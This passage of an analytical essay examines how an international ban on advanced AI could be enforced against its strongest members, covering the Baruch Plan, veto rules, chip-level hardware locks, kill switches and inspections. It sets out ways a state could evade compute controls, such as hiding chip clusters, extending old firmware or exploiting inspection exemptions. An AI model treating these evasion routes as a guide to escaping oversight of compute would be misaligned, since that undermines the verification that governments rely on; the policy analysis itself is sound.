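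At the same meeting, Baruch's deputy John Hancock said that the United States could not be the only judge of when to give up the bombs. General Kenney suggested that the UN's Military Staff Committee check whether the conditions had been met. Because that committee reported to the Security Council, he hoped this would have the advantage of "retaining the veto" over American disarmament, even though the United States was publicly demanding that violators lose their veto.

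Zaidi and Dafoe find another "hidden U.S. veto" in the order of the plan's stages. The plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, so the United States could have learned a great deal and then abandoned the process with little loss. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace criticized this at the time, saying that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

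The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied on 19 June with a plan that was just as one-sided. Countries would ban atomic weapons first and destroy them within three months. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. The United States would have disarmed before anyone could check what Soviet laboratories were doing.

In October, Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov condemned Baruch's proposal as a way of preserving the American monopoly. The Soviets also objected to majority voting. According to a parliamentary record in the National Library of New Zealand, they argued that the control agency would be a trust dominated by the United States, which could always count on a majority. The argument was self-serving, but the concern about votes was reasonable, because majority rule offers little protection to a country whose rival leads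 the majority.

The Soviet position shifted a little. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables in which Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, though only within the Security Council system. According to Kihss's *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (1946), the commission adopted its report, including the ban on the veto, on 30 December, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote had no practical effect because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

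A better voting rule would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked like a mortal threat to the Soviet Union. ControlAI, in *Cold War to Code War*, takes the failure as evidence that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when humanity would benefit. That is fair, but the Soviet Union also had an ordinary reason to refuse, because the deal let its rival keep the bomb longest. Other countries would have the same reason to refuse an AI ban if they had to open their laboratories while the enforcer kept training more powerful models. The MIRI draft avoids this by applying the same training limits to both founders.

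At the August meeting, General Cabell suggested distributing the components of bombs among several powers so that none could use one alone, and letting the Security Council call the parts together when needed. Others objected that a great power could veto the Council's decision, and that the bombs would lose their value if nobody could use them instantly. Under an AI ban, delay would matter less for sanctions than for stopping a nearly finished training run. Cryptographic keys could remove most of the delay by letting several parties authorise an action remotely, but an unwilling party could still refuse.

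### Vetoes and majorities today

The Security Council has fifteen members. A decision to impose sanctions or use force needs nine votes and fails if any of the five permanent members votes against it. The Charter's recusal rule covers only the peaceful settlement of disputes, so a permanent member may vote in its own case when the Council considers coercion. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine.

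The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) have governing boards without vetoes.

| Body | Members | Votes needed for a major decision | Can one accused member block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft's Executive Council | 2 at first | Both | Yes |
| UN Security Council | 15 | 9, with no permanent member against | Yes, if it is a permanent member |
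| IAEA Board of Governors | 35 | Usually a majority of those voting | No |
| OPCW Executive Council | 41 | 28 (two-thirds of all members) | No |

Scher and colleagues name the IAEA's board as a model for their Council and borrow parts of their dispute procedure from the chemical weapons treaty, but they do not adopt majority voting from either. In February 2006, the IAEA's board voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Under a consensus rule, any one of the three opponents could have blocked the referral.

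Great powers can tolerate such boards partly because the boards have little power to coerce anyone. The IAEA can establish that a country has broken its obligations and withdraw technical help, but only the Security Council can impose sanctions that are binding under international law. In November 2017, Russia vetoed the Council's renewal of an investigation that had blamed the Syrian government for chemical attacks. The following June, the OPCW's member states voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself identify those responsible. Because identifying the culprits and imposing sanctions were separate steps, investigators could still do the first, but Russia's veto power protected Syria from UN sanctions.

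An AI ban could separate the steps in the same way. A broad board could decide by majority whether someone had broken the rules, while a smaller body controlled the response. The founders would dislike losing control of the verdict, but they might accept it more readily if the verdict did not automatically authorise force against them.

### Changing who decides

Recusal works badly in a council of two, even though it looks like the simplest repair to the MIRI draft. If the United States had to stand aside from a case about its own conduct, the 2-of-2 rule would become 1-of-1, and China would judge its own accusation alone. Neither country would be likely to sign a treaty on those terms.

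Recusal also does nothing if the rule requires a fixed number of votes in favour. Under 5-of-5, if one member stands aside, only four can vote and the motion fails as if that member had voted no. The treaty would have to reduce the number required or reverse the default. The chemical weapons treaty reverses it for challenge inspections, which go ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's council votes to stop them. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. An AI ban that copied this rule would also have to stop a country from disqualifying a critical member by filing a counter-accusation.

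Seats for middle powers would make recusal more workable. Suppose the Council consisted of the two founders and three middle powers, and a finding against one founder required the votes of the other founder and at least two middle powers. This would prevent the accused from blocking a finding alone and its rival from convicting it alone. With the probabilities used earlier, a justified finding would fail about 28% of the time, compared with 100% under consensus. Even if the rival founder supported every false accusation, fewer than 3% would succeed.

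These figures depend on the middle powers being independent. Founders who picked them together would probably pick friends. Instead, each founder could choose one and the two founders could agree on the third, as parties to commercial arbitration often do. An outside body would need to choose the third if they could not agree. Middle powers could also come under pressure after taking their seats. When Yemen voted in 1990 against authorising force to expel Iraq from Kuwait, the United States cut aid to Yemen. Fixed terms and secret ballots might help a little. Adding seats while keeping the consensus rule would protect outsiders from a deal between the founders, but it would also let more countries shield themselves from enforcement.

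An independent court would take the verdict away from governments. Pearce, in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, suggests learning from the International Criminal Court, because companies and individuals are likely to do much of the forbidden work. Under its principle of complementarity, that court takes a case only if national authorities are unwilling or unable to deal with it properly. A similar AI court could leave an ordinary smuggling case to the country where it happened and step in if the government was protecting the smuggler. Pearce also thinks a treaty would need to oblige third countries to cooperate, since the developers, the company and the data centre might all be in different countries.

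Pearce concedes that governments are unlikely to give an international criminal court power over AI. The United States and China have not joined the existing one. A court for disputes between states would be better suited to accusations against the enforcer. Judges with long, non-renewable terms would be harder to pressure than diplomats, and they would have to publish their reasons. They might be too slow to stop a training run, but they could decide afterwards whether an emergency action had been justified.

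A powerful country can also disable a court without openly defying it. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019 because the United States had refused to approve new judges. If appointments to an AI court needed the consent of both founders, either could do the same. Letting sitting judges stay until their successors arrived would remove some of the incentive to block appointments.

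### Who would carry out a ruling against the strongest member?

The United States and China, the Council's proposed founders, have both rejected international rulings. In 1986, the International Court of Justice held that the United States had acted unlawfully by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. The United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. In 2016, a tribunal hearing a case brought by the Philippines rejected most of China's claims in the South China Sea, and China declared the ruling void. Neither body could force a great power to obey.

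Several critics of the Baruch Plan thought the argument over the veto was beside the point. Wallace argued that if a country broke the atomic treaty, the others could respond as they saw fit, up to declaring war, without the Security Council's permission. Enforcement would therefore depend on whether other countries were willing to act, even if the veto were abolished.

This probably understates what a ruling can do. A government may hesitate to sanction a superpower over disputed intelligence, especially if it would be acting alone. A finding from a body it trusts gives it some confidence that the accusation is true and that others will act too. In the deterrence model, such a finding would raise q, because abuse that others detect may go unpunished if they cannot agree that it happened, but it would not raise L, the harm they can inflict.

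States could make a response more likely by agreeing on it beforehand. For example, a finding of violation could automatically suspend the offender's chip imports and its access to other members' inspection data until a majority voted to restore them. The offender would need that majority to end the penalty, whereas under the MIRI draft it could block one with a single vote. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments would still have to stop the shipments, perhaps while the offender threatened them with tariffs or the loss of military protection.

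## Can technical locks stop one state from acting alone?

A council's ruling against its strongest member takes effect only if other governments are willing to act on it. Some engineers hope to reduce this dependence by designing chips that need other states' approval to start a large training run or to keep a data centre running. Nobody would then have to intercept a shipment or bomb a building to enforce the ruling.

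### A guard beside the chip

The most detailed design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes it for the British research agency ARIA. A manufacturer would seal each AI chip and its memory inside an enclosure with a smaller chip called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions going in or out would pass through the guarantee processor, which could read, encrypt or block them.

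The guarantee processor would mainly record how much computation went into a model. Whenever the AI chip finished part of a training run, the guarantee processor would attach a receipt stating how many operations had gone into the result. It would sign the receipt with a private key, a number that nobody else has, so that others could check the signature but not forge it. The next chip's guarantee processor would add its own count, and the receipts would add up to the total for the finished model. The owner could then prove to a foreign government that a model took less than 10²⁴ FLOP, without revealing the exact figure or how the model works. If the receipts covered a data centre's whole capacity, the owner could also prove that no forbidden run had taken place there.

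States could go beyond this kind of verification and have the guarantee processor enforce rules. Its firmware, the low-level software that runs it, might halt any operation that would take a training run past a built-in limit. If the lock holds, an enforced rule prevents the violation, whereas with verification alone other countries learn of a violation and still have to punish it.

A cheater might cut open the enclosure to bypass the guarantee processor. Sensors would detect the damage and erase the private key, so the chip could never again produce a trusted receipt. In a stricter version, the sensors would also blow microscopic fuses in the AI chip and ruin it. The sensors would have no connection to the guarantee processor, so nobody could trigger them remotely.

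The rules would need to change as algorithms improve. The guarantee processor would accept new firmware only if certain states had signed it. The manufacturer would have installed those states' details during assembly. Each version would expire after perhaps three months, and a chip would stop working if its owner had not installed the next one.

The licence's expiry date also makes a remote off-switch possible. A data centre's owner controls every cable into it and could block a message telling the chips to stop, but forging permission to continue is much harder. Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only reliable remote off-switch is a licence that expires unless somebody renews it.

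The designs and code would be public, so that experts from every country could look for hidden weaknesses. Because published plans do not prove that a factory followed them, states would also have to monitor production and take sample chips apart.

### Who has to sign

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose that a few major states or blocs, the "approvers", should all have to sign any change to the rules. This would stop any one of them from writing rules that favoured itself. Fewer approvers would be needed to extend the existing rules, because otherwise any one of them could hold the world's AI chips hostage by letting the firmware expire.

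Suppose the three approvers are the United States, China and a bloc of other countries. The table compares ways of deciding whether a chip may keep running, and adds the arrangement in Plan A.

| Permission the chip needs | Who can shut it down | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | Only all three together | An approver can license its own chips |
| Any two of the three | Any two together | Two approvers can blackmail the third |
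| All three | Any one | Each approver can blackmail the others |
| The owner's rival (Plan A) | The rival | The owner depends on an adversary |

Aarne and Petrie suggest the first option for operating licences because it protects users from arbitrary shutdown. However, it would not restrain an enforcer that was itself an approver. That would require the enforcer's chips to need someone else's signature, which would give whoever provides it the power to withhold it. The two-of-three rule is probably the best compromise, as it is for a council.

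Signatures also create new ways to cheat. Suppose the approvers agree on a lower training limit, but any one of them can extend the old firmware. The United States could sign the new version in public, secretly extend the old one, and keep using the higher limit in a few data centres. The chips there could not detect that a newer rule existed. Inspectors could have every chip report its firmware version, but the government could claim that the missing chips had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a guarded device that numbers its signatures and cannot issue two that conflict. They leave the details to further research.

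A state that learned to break the locks would be more dangerous. If it found a software flaw and secretly used it to free its own chips, the locks would still restrict everyone else's. If repairs and extensions required its signature, it could then refuse to sign them, and its rivals' chips would stop working.

For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification alone may be more stable than one with enforced rules. They use a simple model of two states to explain why. Each state values the agreement at 1, and values both a catastrophe and losing an AI race at 0. Winning the race is worth V. If the agreement collapses, the race ends in catastrophe with probability p. If it does not, the state that defected first wins with probability w. Neither state gains by defecting as long as

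V(1 − p)w < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the agreement holds unless the first defector has more than a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56%. Locks that keep working on everyone except the defector increase the defector's chance of winning, whereas under verification alone the other state can respond at once with its own unrestricted chips.

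But that response would mean resuming the race that an AI ban is meant to prevent, and small countries without many chips could not do even that. As Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, the model also makes agreements look somewhat safer than they are, because most governments would rather lose a race to another country than suffer a catastrophe.

### What engineers have built

Nobody had built a complete flexHEG when Petrie and colleagues wrote about it in April 2025, but several parts existed. Some AI chips supported confidential computing, which encrypts data while a chip works on it and lets the chip prove what software it is running. Confidential computing did not yet work for jobs spread across several AI chips, such as large training runs, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would support this. OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open-source designs for security chips, could be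 starting points for a guarantee processor. Engineers had also built prototypes of two narrower tools. One lets an outsider test a model without seeing how it works, and hides the test questions from the developer. The other monitors an AI chip by measuring its power use.

The missing parts are harder to develop, and include an enclosure that could withstand a long attack by a government laboratory, software that could check rules across thousands of chips, and a signature arrangement that rival states would accept.

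*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading chip designs. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for frontier development. A manufacturer that started in December 2026 would therefore finish the transition between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, so that the hardware would be in the data centres that companies planned to build this decade.

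Adding a guard to existing chips would be faster, but an attacker could detach it more easily. New firmware would be faster still. Many chips already accept only firmware signed by their manufacturer, and the manufacturer could release a version that needs regular authorisation to keep running. But Nvidia, an American company, would hold the signing key for most leading AI chips, so if the United States were the enforcer, it could control this lock more easily than the others.

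Monitoring could be ready sooner than locks. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that states could verify rules for AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring technology in Plan A would take one to two years. Neither estimate covers a lock that a determined government could not remove.

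### Plan A's kill switches

Under Plan A, countries would keep building data centres while they held back AI progress. A collapse of the agreement would become more dangerous every year, because a defector would have more chips to race with. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the world would have about 100 times as much computing capacity by 2033 as when the pause began. The plan's designers estimate that each tenfold increase makes AI-driven AI research go about five times faster. At that rate, a burst of progress that would have taken a year at the start of the pause would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day by 2040.

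The AI Futures Project proposes that each side be able to destroy the data centres the other has built since the agreement began, so that a collapse of the agreement would return both to roughly where they started. The group calls this mutually assured compute destruction. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, explained the idea in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

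Under one proposal, new American chips would need a regular code from China to keep running, and new Chinese chips would need one from the United States. The two countries would also build their new data centres abroad, with the American ones in Mongolia, for example, and the Chinese ones in Canada. If the agreement collapsed, each country's forces could seize the other's nearby data centres. Kokotajlo expects that the staff would wreck the chips first to keep them from being captured, but their owner would still lose them.

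Putting the sites in foreign countries is meant to avoid a world war. Many American data centres are in northern Virginia, just outside Washington, and a Chinese missile strike there would be an attack on the American homeland. Losing a site in Mongolia would be expensive but much less provocative. Kokotajlo recommends using both methods because politicians may reasonably suspect that someone could hack the codes, while a building's location is hard to fake. He is not committed to Canada or Mongolia, and thinks some countries would volunteer in return for money, part-ownership or a say in how AI develops. A host could also destroy the sites itself, so the two powers would have to choose hosts carefully.

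These switches would provide the heavy punishment that the deterrence model requires. If China caught the United States training a forbidden model, it could stop sending the codes, without waiting years for sanctions to work or having to persuade the Dutch government to withhold equipment.

This threat would be most useful against a covert exemption. It would do little about smaller abuses, because Kokotajlo wants the switch to be so damaging that countries use it only as a last resort. For example, China would be very unlikely to wreck its own economy because American inspectors had stolen trade secrets.

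The punishment would also weaken China relative to the United States. Both countries would keep their older chips in storage, out of reach of the switches. On Forethought's figures for 2040, China would have a little over half as much computing capacity as the United States while the agreement lasted, but only a tenth as much after mutual destruction. A Chinese government that cared mainly about its relative position would therefore have a strong reason not to punish American cheating.

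### Extortion and hesitation

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, points out that a country could use its switch for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, China could trigger mutual destruction and come out ahead, or threaten to do so during a trade dispute. Knowing this, American leaders might never sign.

Kokotajlo replies that a country would not destroy another's chips over a tariff because it would expect retaliation. This is convincing if both countries would lose about the same amount. If one would lose far less, its threat would be believable, and the agreement would have given it a new means of coercion. Negotiators could reduce the imbalance by limiting how many chips each switch covers, but they would have to revise the limits as the two economies changed.

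Forethought is more worried that nobody would press the switch. Nuclear deterrence works because fear of retaliation stops each side from striking first, but here the same fear would stop a country from punishing a defector. If the United States began a forbidden project, China could destroy both countries' data centres or use its own to race. Destroying them would certainly cause immediate economic harm, and might achieve little if the Americans had already copied the model elsewhere. China would also have to destroy the factories that make chips and robots, or the United States would soon rebuild. Under the plan, these would make up most of the physical economy by the 2030s.

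Kokotajlo accepts that other countries might back down if American companies had a plausible argument that their project was safe. He thinks this would still be better than the current situation, because everyone would have had years to study the risks, and because countries that expected the United States to conquer them would press the switch. However, an enforcer planning to dominate others would have a strong incentive to produce a reassuring safety argument.

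False alarms are another danger. The critic notes that radar can show whether missiles are in the air, but experts would probably disagree about whether a rival was close to superintelligence. A crisis over Taiwan would increase the danger. Each government might expect the other to withhold its codes, and decide to withhold its own first.

How long each code lasts would matter a great deal. If codes were valid for 90 days and a violation began at a random point in that period, the defector's chips would run for another 45 days on average, even if its rival noticed at once. That is too slow if the dangerous research takes two weeks. One-day codes would cut the average to 12 hours, but a damaged cable or a cyberattack on the office that issues the codes could shut down a country's AI systems by accident.

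Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. This would prevent hesitation but also remove the people who might recognise a false alarm.

A gentler switch seems more promising. Aarne and Petrie discuss chips that would fall back to a restricted set of rules when their permission expired. The chips could still run small jobs and approved models, but not train new ones. If China withheld its codes, American hospitals could keep using their existing AI while the suspicious training run stopped. China would be more willing to use this switch against a real violation, and a mistake would do less damage. But China might also be more willing to use it in a trade dispute, since retaliation would hurt less. Aarne and Petrie warn that fallback rules would be very hard to build into early versions, partly because engineers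 could not reliably correct mistakes in them later.

Plan A also has no formal procedure for settling disputes before they reach this point. The critic objects that this would leave the two presidents to bargain and threaten. One of the plan's designers replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. The chips could require codes from both the rival and a majority of a neutral panel before they shut down or restart. But a panel that took a week to decide would be too slow for the emergencies Forethought describes.

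A defector might also defeat the switches before anyone used them. It could secretly disable the mechanism on its chips, or fly in troops to defend its foreign data centres. Forethought proposes banning each country's forces from the area around its data centres abroad. Adding more powers would complicate the arrangement. If Europe had some data centres within China's reach and others within America's, neither China nor America could stop a European project alone, and China and Europe could cheat together.

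### The H20 dispute

Any country that uses foreign chips has to worry that they contain a hidden kill switch. In 2025 China accused Nvidia of putting one in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits, according to Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025).

In July 2025, the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to resume H20 sales to China. About two weeks later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company over fears that the chips could be tracked and turned off remotely (Fortune, 2025). In a statement quoted by TRT World, the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and claimed that unnamed American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. Neither point showed that the H20 contained such a feature.

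China summoned Nvidia over possible back doors in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back door that would allow remote control, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. The summons required the company to explain itself and hand over supporting documents, but it was not a penalty under Chinese law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*.

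The Chinese government may have had other motives, since it wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, but its suspicion had some basis. American politicians were openly discussing the feature, and Nvidia could not easily prove that a chip with tens of billions of transistors lacked it. Aarne and Petrie also mention an older reason for distrust, speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards.

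Under Plan A, everyone would know that the chips had a kill switch, but China would still have to wonder whether the United States had hidden a second one in Chinese chips or left a flaw in the public switch on American chips. A state that designed the chips for both countries could cheat in either way.

Aarne and Petrie offer several remedies. Experts from rival countries could design the guard together and demand a reason for every choice, which would make a deliberate weakness harder to hide. Alternatively, each bloc could make its own guarantee processor to the same specification. The data would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. One bloc could then use a back door only if the other bloc's processor had a matching one. Duplication might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the chip's price, which seems affordable. Countries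 outside both blocs could trust the result as long as they believed the blocs were not colluding.

Each bloc could also make the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want them to be hard to open. Aarne and Petrie would not let a bloc make the guarantee processor for its rival's chips, because it could hide a way to shut those chips down. None of these designs would have settled the H20 dispute quickly, because they require engineers from both sides to have worked together before the accusation.

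### Hardware outside the scheme

Locks work only on the chips that have them. Plan A's search would miss a few existing chips, and a country with its own chip industry could start making unlocked ones. Large numbers of unlocked chips would be hard to hide, so locks could still greatly slow a secret superintelligence project.

Most of the enforcement tools need far less hardware. A program that searches satellite photographs for data centres can process thousands of images a second on a single chip. The MIRI draft would let anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without declaring them, and an enforcer could use those chips to run the same program to look for military bases or protest camps.

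Even a locked chip could not detect its owner's intentions. Petrie and colleagues give the example of an AI that looks for vulnerabilities in a computer system. The calculations are the same whether the owner wants to repair the vulnerabilities or exploit them, so a rule strict enough to block attackers would also block the people defending hospitals and power stations.

States could limit the spread of powerful models by encrypting them so that they run only on approved, locked chips. This might work for a large model trained inside the scheme, but it would not cover a small tool trained elsewhere or a locked model's output. If an AI on a locked chip discovered a flaw in a rival's power grid, an intelligence officer could write it down and use it from an ordinary laptop.

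Copies are also very hard to recall. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a program that the National Security Agency had used to break into Windows computers. A month later, other attackers used it to spread the WannaCry virus, which disrupted hospitals across England.

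## Could inspectors discover that the enforcer had exempted itself?

Locks don't restrict chips that an enforcer keeps outside the scheme, so other countries would need inspectors to discover a secret exemption. The inspectors would check that each declared data centre does only what its owner reports, and would look for undeclared ones. The MIRI draft and Plan A rely mainly on the United States and China to inspect each other.

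### Inspections in the MIRI draft

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each party would have to give the technical body a register of its chip clusters above the 16-chip limit, and update it at least every 90 days. Parties would accept continuous monitoring at these sites. If the technical body could not tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. This rule is strong because it puts the burden of proof on the owner, but the United States might be able to use its veto over the technical body to block an order to switch off an American military data centre.

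Under Article X, any party with credible information can request a challenge inspection. Once the Executive Council calls for the inspection, the host country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. During that time, foreign officials may watch the site and search the people and vehicles leaving it. Both the host and the requesting country must approve the inspectors. No country has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year, unless the Council changes the limit.

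A day is too short to empty a large data centre. A hundred thousand H100s fill about 12,500 servers, which together weigh around 1,600 tonnes. The trained model would be much easier to remove, since a model with a trillion parameters can fit on a pocket-sized drive. But the undeclared chips would be a violation even if the inspectors never found the model.

The annual limit would matter if intelligence was poor. If Chinese analysts had narrowed their search to 100 American buildings and had no reason to suspect one more than another, 20 inspections would give them a one-in-five chance of finding the right one that year.

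A more serious weakness is that the Council approves challenge inspections by consensus, so a founder can refuse one on its own soil. If Japan asked to inspect a site in Nevada, the United States could vote no, or vote yes and then reject the proposed inspectors. Refusing would look suspicious, but the government could say, perhaps truthfully, that the site held military secrets.

Scher and colleagues model these inspections on those in the chemical weapons treaty, but they leave out its rule that an inspection goes ahead unless the council stops it. Adopting that rule would remove the founders' veto but might not lead to many inspections. No country requested a challenge inspection in the chemical weapons treaty's first 25 years, probably in part because a mistaken public accusation would be embarrassing.

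The draft compensates for the veto by having the United States and China each run its own verification. Neither could interfere with the other's satellites and intelligence gathering or deliberately hide violations from them. The two countries would also interview each other's AI researchers and place auditors in organisations that might be doing forbidden research. A researcher's own government could send someone to oversee the interview, supposedly to prevent misconduct, but this might intimidate a scientist with something to report.

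China could therefore gather its own evidence of American cheating, though perhaps without entering the building. But if the two founders secretly agreed to exempt each other, neither would have reason to expose it, and both could block inspections requested by anyone else.

### Exceptions that could hide a forbidden project

The enforcer might be able to use AI under the open exceptions in Article IV, without needing a secret building. These exceptions cover medicine, safety tests, self-driving vehicles and "other activities deemed safe by the Director-General". The enforcer could plausibly request one for a narrow AI tool that searches satellite images for data centres.

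These open exceptions would be a poor way to hide forbidden training, because the other founder could veto them and would receive information about the training. For any declared run above 10²² FLOP, the developer would normally have to report the code and data beforehand, and the technical body could ask for copies of the model during training. A developer with permission to train a medical model would therefore find it difficult to train a general-purpose one instead.

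Military and intelligence data centres are more likely places to cheat. Article VII allows lighter inspection of sensitive sites, with more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreigners. Scher and colleagues think armed forces and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, even of computers unrelated to AI. The researchers would still require some proof that these sites were not training forbidden models, but acknowledge that unequal treatment could make the agreement look unfair.

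An enforcer that decided to break its own ban would probably use one of these agencies, so the rule makes inspection weakest where a covert exemption is most likely. As *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out, verification most needs to withstand determined cheating when military AI is not exempt and a secret project could bring a strategic advantage. The founders could reduce this weakness in inspection by requiring sensitive sites to keep their AI chips in a separate building, where foreign inspectors could check them without seeing the rest of the site.

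### How quickly hidden chips could break the limit

An H100 performs up to 990 trillion operations a second (990 TFLOP/s) at the precision the MIRI draft uses to define its capacity. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose a secret project gets 40% of that speed. The time it needs to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is

time in seconds = 10²⁴ ÷ (number of chips × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4).

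For 100,000 chips, this gives about 25,000 seconds, or seven hours. The last column of the table is based on how hard Scher and colleagues think it would be to find sites of each size.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Could other countries find them? |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | Yes, the building and its power supply are hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 3 days | Probably |
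| 1,000 | 29 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 10 months | With difficulty |
| 16 | 5 years | Unlikely, and the owner need not declare them |

Scher and colleagues get shorter times, 2.8 hours with 100,000 chips and two years with 16 chips. They assume that the project uses less precise arithmetic, which doubles the speed, and keeps the chips 50% busy.

Under either set of assumptions, a challenge inspection would be too slow to interrupt a training run on a large hidden cluster. During the 24 hours before inspectors could enter, 100,000 chips could complete three runs at the limit. Inspectors need to find the chips before anyone uses them or find evidence of the training afterwards.

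Inspectors can find a large data centre more easily than a small one because it uses more power. The chips in a cluster of 100,000 draw about 70 megawatts, not counting cooling, while sixteen chips draw about 11 kilowatts. Power lines that can carry 70 megawatts are visible from space. Scher and colleagues also suggest inspecting aluminium smelters in case someone has converted one into a data centre.

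Smaller clusters are much harder for foreigners to find, because the best search methods require the powers of the home government, which can question technicians, run sting operations against smugglers and compel companies to report their chips. A government hiding its own chips would be running the search for them. Foreign inspectors could still check samples of sales records, and Scher and colleagues expect even classified projects to have bought chips through traceable suppliers at some point.

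So an enforcer could plausibly hide 1,000 chips and break the legal limit in a month. The resulting model would be slightly smaller than DeepSeek-V3 and probably not very dangerous. A training run 1,000 times larger would take the same chips 80 years. If the enforcer's scientists secretly cut the computation needed by a factor of three each year, the 80 years would shrink to about 40 days after six years. A small secret team would probably make slower progress, since the threefold estimate describes a whole industry with huge numbers of chips for experiments. Even so, inspectors who looked only for large data centres would gradually become less useful.

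### Plan A's audited data centres

Under Plan A, each country's auditors would install monitoring equipment in the other's licensed data centres, called whitesites, inspect it for tampering, and check what the chips were doing. Other auditors would work in the chip factories and follow new chips to the whitesites, so a secret project could not easily grow after the agreement began.

The AI Futures Project's estimate that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips is based on how concentrated the industry is. According to Astral Codex Ten, most chips are in data centres the size of small cities, and investigators could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Rodriguez and Cox, in their summary of the plan, say that about 99% of the computing capacity relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. They estimate that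 the monitoring hardware would initially cost a few billion dollars and would add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

Plan A assumes that each government will hide as many chips as it can. It predicts that a project with the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade, mainly because AI researchers need computing power to test ideas as well as to train the final model. In one version of the scenario, the secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029. Plan A would also restrict research into better algorithms and let legal AI improve mostly through additional chips, because a secret project could get an algorithm through spying but could not get 100 million chips that way.

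This argument is weaker under the MIRI draft. On the table's assumptions, 500,000 hidden chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under an hour and a half. Under Plan A, their owner would still be competing with legal projects that had far more chips and kept improving. A halt would stop everyone else's general-purpose AI from improving, so even a slow secret project could eventually overtake it.

The 98.5% figure is also better evidence about China than about the United States. The designers modelled a Chinese government diverting chips while competent American investigators looked for them. If the United States cheated, Chinese investigators would depend partly on sales records from Nvidia and other American companies, and Washington could pressure those companies to falsify them. The investigators could compare the records with TSMC's, but Washington might be able to pressure TSMC too, because Taiwan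 relies on American military support. The estimate could still be right for American chips, but that would need a separate argument.

Smuggling shows how many chips can escape a government's control. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in violation of American export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's total computing capacity and more than the secret project has in the scenario. Under Plan A, the Chinese government would be expected to help find these chips, and many may already be in ordinary commercial data centres. But if the government wanted to hide some, it could start with those already missing from official records.

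A breakthrough in algorithms could undermine the estimate altogether. In the discussion under *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan, one commenter proposed restricting the publication of AI research and placing Chinese officials in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. Another replied that if researchers then discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know it. Each could secretly use it on a small number of chips, and neither could tell whether the other had. Publishing the method would be worse, since many other groups could then use it.

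### Which methods are ready

Scher and Thiergart (2024) concluded in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a review for MIRI, that inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. They also thought that interviews and whistleblower programmes were likely to work. Most of the other methods they examined needed years of research. For instance, chips could report their own locations, but a government that extracted a chip's private key could make it report a false location.

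Satellites can already help find large data centres. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as one method among several, because what companies publish about their sites is not enough. A satellite image can show that a building has grown, but not whether its chips are running models for customers or training a forbidden one.

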